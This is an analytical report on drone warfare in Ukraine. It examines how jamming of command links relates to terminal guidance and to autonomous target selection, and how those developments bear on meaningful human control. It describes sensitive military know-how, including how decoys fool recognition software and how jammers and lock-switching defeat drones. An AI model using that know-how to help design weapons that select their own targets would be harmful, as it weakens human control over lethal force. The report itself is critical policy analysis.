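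The link doesn't have to be continuous either. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describes a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that loses its link, searches a set area by itself and then flies back towards its operator until it can report what it found. People then decide what to do about the target. If the drone has to fly back ten kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, its report is six minutes old when it arrives. The delay hardly matters for a bunker, but a tank may have moved several kilometres by then.

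### Which missions can keep a live link

An army can usually keep an operator connected to a drone's live video out to about 25 kilometres by using fibre-optic cable, if it can get enough cable and the ground isn't too overgrown. That range covers much of what FPV drones do, including attacks on moving vehicles. Relays can keep an operator connected out to about 150 kilometres, well enough to attack a railway yard or a fuel depot. Losing the link on these longer missions also does less damage to human control, because people can choose a fixed target before launch and mainly need the link to correct the course or call off the attack.

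Molloy reports that Ukraine has tested drones at ranges of more than 3,000 kilometres. No drone cable is that long, and an army can hardly maintain a chain of relays across that much enemy territory, so a live link at such distances depends on satellites and whoever runs them.

The hardest targets are mobile ones far behind the front, such as a missile launcher that fires and drives away. A picture a few minutes old is useless against them, and the operator needs good video where it is hardest to get. Without a satellite link, an army has to leave such targets alone, attack them with something else, or let the weapon find and select them itself.

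## Which tasks have moved from the operator to the weapon

Manufacturers and journalists may call a drone autonomous if it can navigate without satellite signals, steer itself onto a target its operator has marked, or choose the target itself. A drone can have any one of these abilities without the others, and only the last takes the decision about whom to attack away from a person. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

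| Task | What the machine does | What a person still decides | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Works out its position from cameras and other sensors, and follows a route | The destination, the target and whether to attack | Routine on long-range strike drones |
| Terminal guidance | Keeps a marked target in view and steers into it | Which target to attack, and when to hand over the steering | Standard on Russia's mass-produced Molniya; in regular use in Ukraine, though pilots still fly most drones |
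| Target selection | Searches an area and picks something to attack | Where and when to launch, and what the software looks for | Probable on some of Russia's V2U drones; one reported Ukrainian test in 2024 |

### Finding the way without satellites

The simplest navigation aid is a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. VGI-9, one of the most widely used targeting systems on Ukrainian FPV drones, has this feature. According to CSIS, the pilot turns it on when jamming disrupts the link, and the drone flies straight ahead until it leaves the jammed area.

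On a longer flight, the drone has to track its position. A downward-facing camera can measure how far the ground has shifted between pictures, and the drone's computer converts that shift into distance. The computer also needs the drone's height, because the same shift means ten times the distance at ten times the height. Errors add up, so an estimate that is off by 1 per cent puts the drone a kilometre out after 100 kilometres. The computer can correct this by comparing the camera picture with stored images of the terrain, although snow, fog or open water leave little to compare.

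Ukraine's long-range drones depend on this kind of matching to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. People still do much of the work. Planners usually choose more than 1,000 waypoints for each route to avoid air defences. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page plan describing the target and the mission minute by minute. The Lyutyi flies parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual.

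Better navigation can help people find targets they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine, first against seven powerful jammers on a test range and then at the front. The drone flew 95 kilometres into contested territory without GPS, found a battery of Buk anti-aircraft missiles and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike, but it did not make the decision to attack.

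Ground robots have been slower to follow. In early 2025, CSIS wrote that Ukrainian companies had largely not explored autonomous ground navigation. By November 2026, Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reported that one company was moving an autonomy module for ground robots towards mass production. The saving in the headline comes from a combat unit's statistics and refers to robots, so it does not show who picks targets.

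### Steering onto a marked target

With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this to CSIS with its module, which costs roughly $50 to $100. The pilot brought a moving truck into an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. In the next step, called the lock, a red square appeared around the truck and the module took over the steering.

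The software then tracks the truck. Broadly, it searches each new picture for the patch that best matches the one the pilot marked, and steers to keep that patch in the middle of the view. The truck's image grows and changes shape as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the patch it searches for.

The drone loses its lock when nothing in the picture matches well enough, perhaps because smoke hides the truck or the truck has turned a corner. Software can use the truck's last movement to estimate where it should reappear, and search there. It is worse if the lock shifts to something else, such as another vehicle passing in front, and the software still finds a good match. Russia's Molniya may be prone to this. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, its guidance follows a moving object that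 stands out from the background, without classifying it. Such a system presumably cannot detect that it has switched from an army truck to a bus.

The Russians reportedly intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video, which a Telegram channel then published. It shows how quickly tasks can pass from the operator to the drone. The drone lost its signal several times on the way, Euromaidan Press reports. At 56 seconds, the screen showed that the system was waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the drone had locked on and the message had changed from "Aim" to "Attacking".

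Terminal guidance helps against jamming partly because many jammers have a short range. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. Ukrainian recognition software used to work from about 300 metres, but its range in combat had increased to an average of one kilometre. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that last kilometre in 36 seconds. It is within the jammer's radius for only the final 7 to 11 seconds, and by then it no longer needs its pilot. If the link fails, however, the pilot cannot take back a decision made half a minute earlier. A jammer that blocks the video before the pilot has found a target also still defeats the drone.

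### How much it improves the hit rate

The most widely quoted benefit comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation (including terminal guidance) raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS bases this on interviews, in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. It does not report a count of flights or a comparison of the same crews with and without guidance. Companies that make these systems also have an interest in the improvement appearing large.

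CSIS says that a crew may now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The average number of drones used per hit is one divided by the hit rate, so eight or nine drones per hit means a hit rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of the range for drones without guidance. The paper's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits only the top of that range. Starting from 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

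The choice of baseline matters a lot. The same paper reports that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. Jajcay's Ukrainian team did slightly better than that, counting hits where the drone did not explode.

| Flights | Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 |
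| Highly skilled pilots, CSIS | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Jajcay's team, counting hits that did not explode | about 53% | 1.9 |
| With guidance, CSIS | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

To reach a hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent, Jajcay's team would have needed terminal guidance to save about half to three quarters of the 37 per cent of flights that the team lost to radio interference. That is possible if pilots usually lost the link near the target, but it would improve the team's hit rate by a third to a half, not by a factor of three or four. CSIS's figures therefore probably describe the gain for inexperienced crews better than for good ones. This would also explain why a Forbes report, according to a Euromaidan Press headline, could mention a claimed hit rate of 80 per cent for Ukrainian AI drones and still rate human pilots as superior.

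A hit also does not always destroy the target. CSIS's interviewees expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the marked point. A pilot with a working link can aim for a tank's thin armour, whereas the software may hit the tank somewhere else. Crews may then need a second or third drone to destroy it, and the hit rate does not reflect those extra drones.

The modules can justify their price even if they improve hit rates by less than the most optimistic figures suggest. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, the cost per hit falls if the hit rate rises by more than a fifth, for example from 20 per cent to 25. Training also takes less time. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

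### How common terminal guidance has become

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By mid-2026, CSIS described target recognition and navigation assistance as already routine there. But *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, Reuters, June 2026) reported that pilots still flew most drones. Both accounts can be true, since a pilot also flies a guided drone for most of its journey. Neither gives the share of drones that had these features.

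Russia's Molniya, a simple winged drone made of foam and plywood, is a clearer example of mass use. CSIS found that all mass-produced versions come with basic terminal guidance. The original model reportedly cost around $300. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, more sophisticated attack drones that cost around $50,000 each.

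How much a Lancet does by itself is less certain. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on a feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who looked at footage of such an attack told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering to the end. The operator and the specialists may both be right if operators use the feature only sometimes.

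### When the machine chooses the target

Software can recognise targets and still leave the operator to select them. The Ukrainian company ZIR System makes software that can pick out infantry, tanks and artillery in a drone's video, as well as civilian cars and minivans. On an ordinary mission, it points out possible targets and the pilot chooses among them. CSIS reports that ZIR wants to make the system fully autonomous, and that an open-source autopilot allows it to carry out a stored mission to find and attack targets within a set zone without communication. Much of the difference between recommending a target and selecting one may therefore lie in the software and its settings, which are hard to judge from the outside.

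The software can also make the wrong decision about whether to attack an object it has identified correctly. For example, a drone may correctly recognise a minivan without detecting who is inside.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a Russian winged drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, is the best candidate for a weapon in regular use that chooses its own targets. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's defence intelligence service as saying that the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". It carries an Nvidia computer module that reportedly runs an image-recognition network. *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* (Kohanets) says that the drone navigates by comparing its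 camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, and that Russian forces were using it mainly in Ukraine's Sumy region in June 2025.

CSIS concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system", the V2U drone. Part of the evidence is that the drones Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, while those it recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Mezha Media's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov knew of at least three such drones.

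A drone without a receiver cannot take orders in flight, so nobody can have approved its target after launch. Somebody may still have chosen the target beforehand and stored its coordinates or picture. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drone selected the target itself, but the missing receiver alone does not prove that it did.

CSIS also relies on how the drones behave. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves, and even decided as a group. But the drones that Ukraine recovered in the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have seen the vehicles and redirected the seven drones. CSIS suggests that the drones might coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings,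 but acknowledges that this is an inference.

Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that Beskrestnov found a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem in February 2026. Russia uses networks of these modems to control its drones in real time, according to UNITED24 Media. At least some V2Us may therefore have an operator who can choose the target or call off the attack. Russia may be flying versions with and without a link, or it may have decided to restore the link.

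Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian specialists and officials, who have recovered the drones but are also at war with the country that made them. The claim that a newer Shahed model, the MS001, identifies targets on its own also comes from a Ukrainian military official, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) identifies a New Scientist report of the same title, published on 10 June 2026, as the original report. One of the institute's professors commented for the New Scientist report, which describes a test around the middle of 2024 near the eastern Ukrainian towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

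The only source for the story is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. According to Glavnoe.in.ua, he said that a military unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to a section of the front, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. He said the unit had no link to the drones after launch and received no video from them.

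With no video, the unit had to send piloted drones to see what had happened. Kokhanovskyy said these showed that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck". This is weak evidence of who or what killed the soldiers, because other weapons were in use along that part of the front. Even if the account is right, hitting about three targets with ten drones is no better than a good pilot would have managed. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who commented on the report concluded that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping people in the loop. Kokhanovskyy said that "we never implemented it more widely".

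He was not at the test. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that his current company did not take part either, although he said he had first-hand information about the project. He also has a commercial interest in the subject and thinks Ukraine should relax its rules. None of this makes the story false, and a manufacturer who wanted to advertise the technology could have invented a more impressive result, but it is still one person's second-hand account of an event that left no public record.

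Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports Kyiv's official position that Ukraine does not field weapons that can select and attack targets without human involvement. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, that would rule out the terminal guidance Ukrainian forces openly use. Tom's Hardware more plausibly describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules.

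The official position and Kokhanovskyy's account could both be true, because a government can truthfully say it does not field a weapon that one of its units tried once and then abandoned.

### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS wrote in a mid-2026 paper that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the drone itself, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the paper, however, it wrote that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Kateryna Bondar wrote or co-wrote this paper and the two earlier CSIS studies, so the contradiction isn't a disagreement between research teams.

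This may be partly because the paper sets a very high standard for end-to-end autonomy. Given only a goal, the drone would have to plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target and decide how to strike it. A V2U with no modem that flies a preplanned route and attacks whatever vehicle its software picks out would not meet this standard. It would still meet the Pentagon's definition, which depends only on who selects the target. If the Ukrainian analysis of the recovered drones is correct, Russia has probably used autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's sense since at least late 2025.

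Later reports do not contradict this. Small Wars Journal's August 2026 account of the Chasiv Yar test still relied on Kokhanovskyy for the claim. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that systems could eventually outpace the people who make combat decisions, but Ukraine's stated principle was still to keep a human in the loop.

That principle may be hardest to uphold in air defence. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. An attack drone in the open sky is easier to recognise than a soldier in a ruined town, and no one is on board if the software gets it wrong. An operator who has to approve dozens of interceptions within a few minutes will also have little time to examine each one.

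## Do vulnerable links push militaries toward autonomy?

Opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons have both predicted that jamming will lead to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow (2007), a philosopher who thinks using such weapons would be unethical, responded in *Killer Robots* to the reassurance that a person would approve every attack. He called the communications needed for human oversight "an obvious weak point". He wrote that an enemy would attack them early and might disable a whole robot force that way, whereas a weapon that needed no supervision would survive better and reach further. He therefore expected "strong pressure" to let weapons choose their targets, and thought that once one country could do this, the others would all have a powerful reason to follow.

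Thurnher (2012), in *No One at the Controls*, made much the same prediction but recommended autonomous weapons. A US Army lawyer on the Naval War College faculty, he was thinking of enemies such as China that could jam satellite communications. Without a constant connection to an operator, he wrote, "tethered systems are incapable of completing their missions". Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, want a ban but accept that removing the link could offer "even stronger insurance against communications disruption or hijacking".

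UNIDIR is more cautious. Its March 2026 briefing listed both fibre-optic cable and autonomous weapons as responses to interference. In October it published *Electronic Warfare and Innovations in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026), a report on how electronic warfare is shaping drones and the implications for arms control. The programme for its November conference, *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), calls the radio spectrum "a driver of military innovation" that arms control discussions have underexplored. That wording does not specify what kind of innovation results.

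Sparrow, Thurnher, and Altmann and Sauer all predict that vulnerable links will push militaries toward autonomy, but they reason from what a sensible army would do, not from data on what armies have done. Opponents of autonomous weapons need the prediction to show that promises of human oversight won't last, and supporters need it to show that autonomy is necessary. So the agreement among these writers is only weak evidence that they are right.

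Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Command links will often fail in war.
2. A weapon that needs its link loses most of its value when the link fails.
3. Better links cannot solve the problem.
4. The autonomy that does solve it has to include target selection, not only guidance.
5. Decisions made on board are harder for an enemy to disrupt than a link.

If a weapon meets all five conditions, an army facing a capable enemy has a strong reason to let it select its own targets, but few weapons meet all five.

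### How much a weapon loses with its link

Links fail often in Ukraine, where Jajcay's team lost more than a third of its flights to radio interference. They failed much less in the wars that made armed drones famous, such as the one in Iraq. But enemies jam links partly in response to drones, and an expert told Swissinfo that the spread of drones had led to a spread of jammers. An army that relies heavily on links should therefore expect them to fail more often.

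Sparrow's fear that one successful attack could disable a whole robot force applies to weapons that share a satellite network or a control centre. The closest known event to such an attack is the Starlink failure of July 2025. Small drones that connect directly to their pilots' handsets have no shared point of failure, so an enemy has to jam them area by area.

Losing the link harms a drone's mission most when a person still has to find or choose the target after take-off. Thurnher's claim that weapons without a link are "incapable" of completing their missions is nearly true of a simple FPV drone, whose pilot has to find the target and steer into it, but it is too strong as a general rule. A reconnaissance drone can store its pictures and bring them home. A long-range drone sent to strike a power station may lose only the chance of a late correction, because somebody chose the target before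 launch.

### What Germany did about jamming

The question of whether to improve the link or remove the operator arose with the first generation of guided bombs. In August 1943 German aircraft began attacking Allied ships with bombs that a crewman steered by radio. He watched a flare in the bomb's tail and corrected its path with a small joystick. On 9 September one of these bombs, the Fritz X, sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was sailing to surrender to the Allies.

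Allied ships were carrying jammers by that autumn. The first ones did little good, partly because they covered the wrong frequencies. Better ones followed in 1944, and the bombs became much less dangerous, both because of the jamming and because Allied fighters were shooting down the bombers.

German engineers responded by building versions of the bombs that unrolled a wire behind them, so that the crewman could keep steering without radio. They also worked on seekers that would guide a bomb without him, for example by homing on a radar transmitter, as the Israeli Harpy does today. Neither the wire-guided bombs nor the radar seekers saw regular service before the war ended, so nobody learned which would have worked better.

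Even in this early case, jamming was only one of the reasons for removing the operator. A crew that steered its bomb all the way had to stay within sight of the target while ships and fighters shot at the bomber. With a homing bomb, the crew could have turned away after release.

After the war, militaries used both solutions, mostly at different ranges. For decades, soldiers steered anti-tank missiles over wires at ranges of up to a few kilometres. Navies wanted to hit ships beyond the horizon, so they mostly gave their missiles radar seekers. The crew usually still chose which ship or group of ships to attack, but could not always control which ship the seeker locked onto.

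### Whether better links are enough

Present-day links similarly use cable for the first 25 kilometres or so, relays out to about 150 kilometres and satellites beyond that. Better links can therefore solve the problem in most cases near the front, but usually not for moving targets far behind it if the army has no satellite service it can trust.

Cable has not made radio obsolete, even at short range. In Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who heads the Ukrainian jammer manufacturer Kvertus, says fibre-optic drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025, partly because the cable makes it harder to manoeuvre in towns.

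Radio links have improved too. According to Filimonov, Russia keeps changing its control protocols and frequencies and has added protection against injected commands. He says jammers that only broadcast noise have lost much of their effective range, though he sells a newer kind of jammer and so has an interest in saying that the old kind no longer works. If he is even partly right, a designer cannot assume that a weapon with a radio link will be useless in five years.

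Even a link that resists jamming can expose a drone, because an enemy can locate it from the signal it transmits when sending video back. Raising the transmitter's power to overcome jamming makes detection easier. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to be stealthier because they can keep radio silence. They also note that chains of short line-of-sight links can already carry orders without necessarily revealing where a drone is, and a cable gives off no radio signal. But a designer whose drone has to cross hundreds of kilometres unnoticed may want radio silence even if nobody is jamming.

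### Guidance or target selection

The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether terminal guidance would be enough, with a pilot still marking the target. In an invented example, a pilot with a working link hits the target on half of all flights, and terminal guidance does equally well once the pilot has marked a target. A weapon that has to find and select the target by itself hits the right one on 35 per cent of flights.

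Out of 100 flights near the front, the link holds throughout on 60, fails after the pilot has marked the target on 30, and fails before the pilot has marked it on 10. Out of 100 flights far behind the front, the link holds throughout on 5, fails after marking on 5, and fails before marking on 90.

| Design | Hits per 100 flights near the front | Hits per 100 flights far behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot only | 30 | 2.5 |
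| Pilot with terminal guidance | 45 | 5 |
| Pilot with terminal guidance, and target selection if the link fails early | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| Target selection only, no link | 35 | 35 |

Near the front, terminal guidance adds 15 hits, and target selection adds only another 3.5. An army there could refuse to let weapons choose targets and lose few hits. Far behind the front, guidance barely helps, because the pilot has rarely seen a target before the link fails. Target selection accounts for nearly all the hits there. Keeping the link adds only 1.5, which may not justify its cost and transmissions.

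Even in the example, a design with a link does better than one without it in both places. Jamming alone justifies adding abilities for use when the link fails, but not removing the link. An army would need another motive to remove it, such as saving money, keeping radio silence or avoiding forged orders. The table also counts every strike that misses the right target as harmless, although a weapon that selects its own targets could sometimes hit a bus instead.

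Events in Ukraine roughly fit the left-hand column. Terminal guidance has become standard on Russia's mass-produced Molniya. Filimonov says that mass-produced drones able to find and strike targets without an operator did not emerge in 2025, though tests were under way. The V2U doesn't necessarily contradict him, because Russia may have built it only in small numbers. Terminal guidance may also have spread faster simply because it is easier to build. If so, the balance could change as recognition software improves.

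The right-hand column resembles an older American project, the US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. Sparrow describes it as a small munition that was to search 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles, identify its target and choose among three warhead settings. Crews would have sent it to an area because they did not know exactly where the target was. The Air Force's actual enemies at the time could do little to jam its aircraft, so the difficulty of finding mobile targets was probably reason enough to make the weapon autonomous.

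### From the link to the sensor

A weapon with no receiver is immune to command-link jamming and forged orders. But it still has to recognise its target from sensor data, which an enemy can interfere with. UNIDIR says that electronic warfare can disrupt parts of a drone, including its sensors, and that misidentification is one possible result.

The oldest trick is to use a decoy. Recognition software learns from example pictures and then searches the camera's view for similar patterns. It identifies a missile launcher only by those patterns, so an object with the right shape, and the right warmth if the camera is infrared, may be identified as one.

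Suppose an army hides 10 real launchers among 40 decoys. The attacker's software selects 9 of the launchers but also 20 of the decoys, so fewer than a third of its targets are real. If an operator checks each target and rejects 10 of those decoys but none of the launchers, the share rises to nearly half.

Decoys fool people as well, and an operator looking at a small, grainy picture may do no better than the software. But a person can draw on information from outside the picture, such as a report that the real launchers left the area yesterday. An operator who discovers that the launchers in a certain field are wooden can also warn the others within hours. Weapons that run the same software will all make the same mistake until somebody updates them, and without a return link, the army may not find out that they are hitting decoys.

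This problem dates back to the first guided bombs. In September 1943, the month the *Roma* sank, German submarines began using a torpedo that homed on the noise of ships' propellers. It had no link for the Allies to jam, but within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers that drew it away from the ship.

Radar-homing missiles had a similar problem. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank an Israeli destroyer with Soviet-made Styx missiles. In the 1973 war, Egyptian and Syrian boats fired around fifty of them at Israeli missile boats and hit none, because the Israelis confused the seekers with jamming and clouds of metal strips.

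An enemy may also be able to influence when a weapon is allowed to fire. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, points out that smoke, decoys and interference can degrade a weapon's picture of its surroundings, and that intermittent interference might prematurely restore its permission to attack. His article proposes design improvements and reports no case of this happening.

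Dropping the link doesn't protect drones from simpler defences either. Altmann and Sauer mention nets, fences and trained hunting birds, which work equally well against remotely controlled and autonomous drones. They also warn that an enemy who breaks into a computer network can steal the software, which would presumably make it easier to find ways to fool it.

It is unclear whether a weapon's onboard decisions are harder to disrupt than its command link. A jammer can affect every drone in range at once, while decoys protect only the places where they are set up. But unlike decoys, jammers disrupt friendly radios and reveal their own position. Designers can make a weapon harder to deceive by combining several kinds of sensor, though this raises its cost. Armies have used too few weapons that make their own decisions for published hit rates to settle the question.

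### Why Russia gave the Shahed an operator

Russia's long-range drones have moved in the opposite direction to the one Sparrow and Thurnher predicted. The original Shahed had no command link, but Filimonov reports that Ukrainians began finding cameras, antennas and mesh modems in downed Shaheds in the second half of 2025. He says Russian operators had already steered such drones into moving trains, and mentions attacks on the railway between Kovel and Kyiv.

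Filimonov sells equipment for jamming such links, but several other Ukrainian sources also describe drones controlled this way. He argues that a defender who first finds out where and on what frequencies the modems are transmitting can disrupt their connection without much power.

Russia most likely accepted a link that Ukraine can jam because a stored route is useless against a moving train. The risk was also small if a Shahed that loses its link goes on to a stored target, because jamming then only makes it work like the older model. The US Navy made a similar choice in the 2000s, when it gave a new version of its Tomahawk cruise missile a two-way satellite link so that crews could redirect it in flight. Earlier versions of both weapons had worked without a link for years, and their makers added one because an operator made them more useful.

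This is good evidence that an army at war can decide a vulnerable link is worth having. It is weaker evidence that armies prefer operators to onboard target selection, because a drone that hunts trains needs one or the other, and a link was probably easier to build in 2025. Russia has also pursued onboard target selection on the V2U and, if a Ukrainian official is right, on a newer Shahed model. Video from drones with operators could help train the software that later replaces those operators, although no public evidence shows that Russia is using it for this.

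### Other reasons for autonomy

Some weapons became autonomous even though they had no remote link to protect. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a philosophical paper in favour of autonomous weapons, describes defensive guns such as the American Phalanx, which can identify and attack incoming missiles by itself according to criteria that its operator has set. The crew is on the same ship, so jamming does not explain the gun's autonomy. According to the paper, the main reason for leaving people out is "sheer speed". It gives a reaction time of under 400 milliseconds for a German system that protects tanks. A rocket that flies at 300 metres a second from a launcher 200 metres away arrives in two thirds of a second, too soon for a person to approve a response.

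Altmann and Sauer think speed is also the stronger motive for remotely controlled weapons, and call removing the delay between order and response "much more" important than protection from interference. They quote Paul Scharre, who later wrote *Army of None* (2018), as saying that victory in a fight between swarms may depend on which side's algorithms coordinate better and react faster. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, and would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than a human can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

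Thurnher lists personnel costs first among the reasons for autonomy, ahead of speed and jamming. He says it takes scores of people, from pilots to intelligence analysts, to operate a single remotely controlled aircraft. The American armed forces went from fewer than 50 drones in 2000 to more than 7,000 in 2010. He also cites a forecast of units in which 150 soldiers would work with 2,000 robots. That is about 13 robots per soldier, more than one person could control by hand even over a perfect link.

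Rivalry between states is another motive for autonomy. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that the Pentagon has requested nearly $55 billion for autonomous weapons in the 2027 fiscal year, an increase of 24,000 per cent. That implies only about $230 million the year before, so the comparison probably covers one budget line rather than all Pentagon spending on such weapons. The site also quotes the New York Times as reporting that the American company Anduril began making AI-backed drones three months ahead of schedule, as part of an effort to close a gap with China.

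These motives call for different kinds of autonomy. An army short of operators can automate tasks such as landing, as with the Reaper, or let one person supervise many drones, which still requires links. An army worried about speed needs weapons that fire without waiting for a person, but it can often keep a crew nearby. An army that expects jamming has reason to want weapons that can operate alone for part of a flight. Better links would remove the pressure toward autonomy if vulnerable links were its only cause, but they would do little about the shortage of pilots or the fear of falling behind.

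Autonomous functions spread in Ukraine after jamming became intense, as Sparrow and Thurnher would have expected. But in the same years, small computers that can recognise objects became cheap and both armies needed more pilots, so the causes are hard to separate. CSIS reports that Ukrainian pilots use some of the functions specifically to get through jammed areas, so jamming accounts for part of the demand, but nobody has shown how large a part.

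Militaries also have reasons to limit autonomy. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which encourages commanders to keep people involved as a safeguard.

### The missions that fit the argument

| Mission | Is the link likely to fail? | Would a better link be enough? | Does the weapon have to select the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
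| Attacking vehicles near the front | Often | Usually, with cable | Seldom, because guidance covers the last part of the flight |
| Attacking a fixed site far behind the front | Often | Not essential | No, because people choose the site before launch |
| Hunting mobile launchers far behind the front | Often | Only with a reliable satellite link | Yes, if the army cannot use another weapon |
| Stopping incoming missiles | Seldom, because the crew is nearby | It would not save enough time | Often, because of speed |
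| Hunting ships or submarines under water | Nearly always | Only at short range, with cable | Yes, if the target can move |

Vulnerable links are a strong reason to let weapons select targets in only two of these missions. Under water, communication is difficult even without enemy interference, because seawater absorbs most radio waves within a short distance and communication by sound is slow. Thurnher considers the sea's depths one of the better places for autonomous weapons, since few civilians are likely to be nearby. He also suggests the demilitarised zone in Korea, and wars against a declared enemy force whose members and equipment are easy to recognise. He advises against using the weapons where fighters and civilians mix.

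Mobile launchers are a harder case. Thurnher thinks they are valuable enough that a commander might accept more harm to civilians to destroy one. But crews can hide a launcher in a town or under a motorway bridge, among similar-sized civilian lorries. The link is likely to fail there, and software is also more likely to select the wrong vehicle. Thurnher wants commanders to be able to recall these weapons at once, and wants the weapons to request guidance when predicted civilian deaths are too high. Both safeguards need a working link, but the risk of losing that link was one of his reasons for autonomy.

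## Does human control need a working link?

A weapon that loses its link can no longer receive orders. Whether it is then out of human control depends on the definition of control, which is unsettled. Article 36, a British organisation that presses for public scrutiny of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even people who want to make it a legal requirement disagree about what it entails. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes much of the deadlock over autonomous weapons to the phrase.

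Under some definitions of human control, people can exercise all the necessary control before launch. Under others, control has to last until impact, so a remote operator needs a working link.

### What the main accounts require

Article 36 starts from the premise that most people reject the idea of a machine using force with no human control. Its second premise is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer suggests it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't really in control.

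Article 36 originally wanted the operator to have adequate information, to start the attack by a deliberate act and to answer for the result. Article 36 (2016) added predictable, reliable and understandable technology, and "a potential for timely intervention". What a commander knows about the surroundings goes out of date, so the commander may need some way to stop a weapon that operates for longer. A larger search area also reduces control, because the commander can predict less of what the weapon will meet.

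Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned this into questions for the officials who review new weapons. Can the weapon report enough for a commander to judge whether it should continue? Can the commander switch it off or change its instructions? For a remote weapon, the first depends on the return link and the second on the command link.

Human Rights Watch (2016) applies the term "human control" to selecting and engaging targets. On that reading, a drone that loses its link and flies home by itself raises no problem of human control.

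*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) sets a standard that people can meet entirely before launch. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon properly, and operators must have trained on it.

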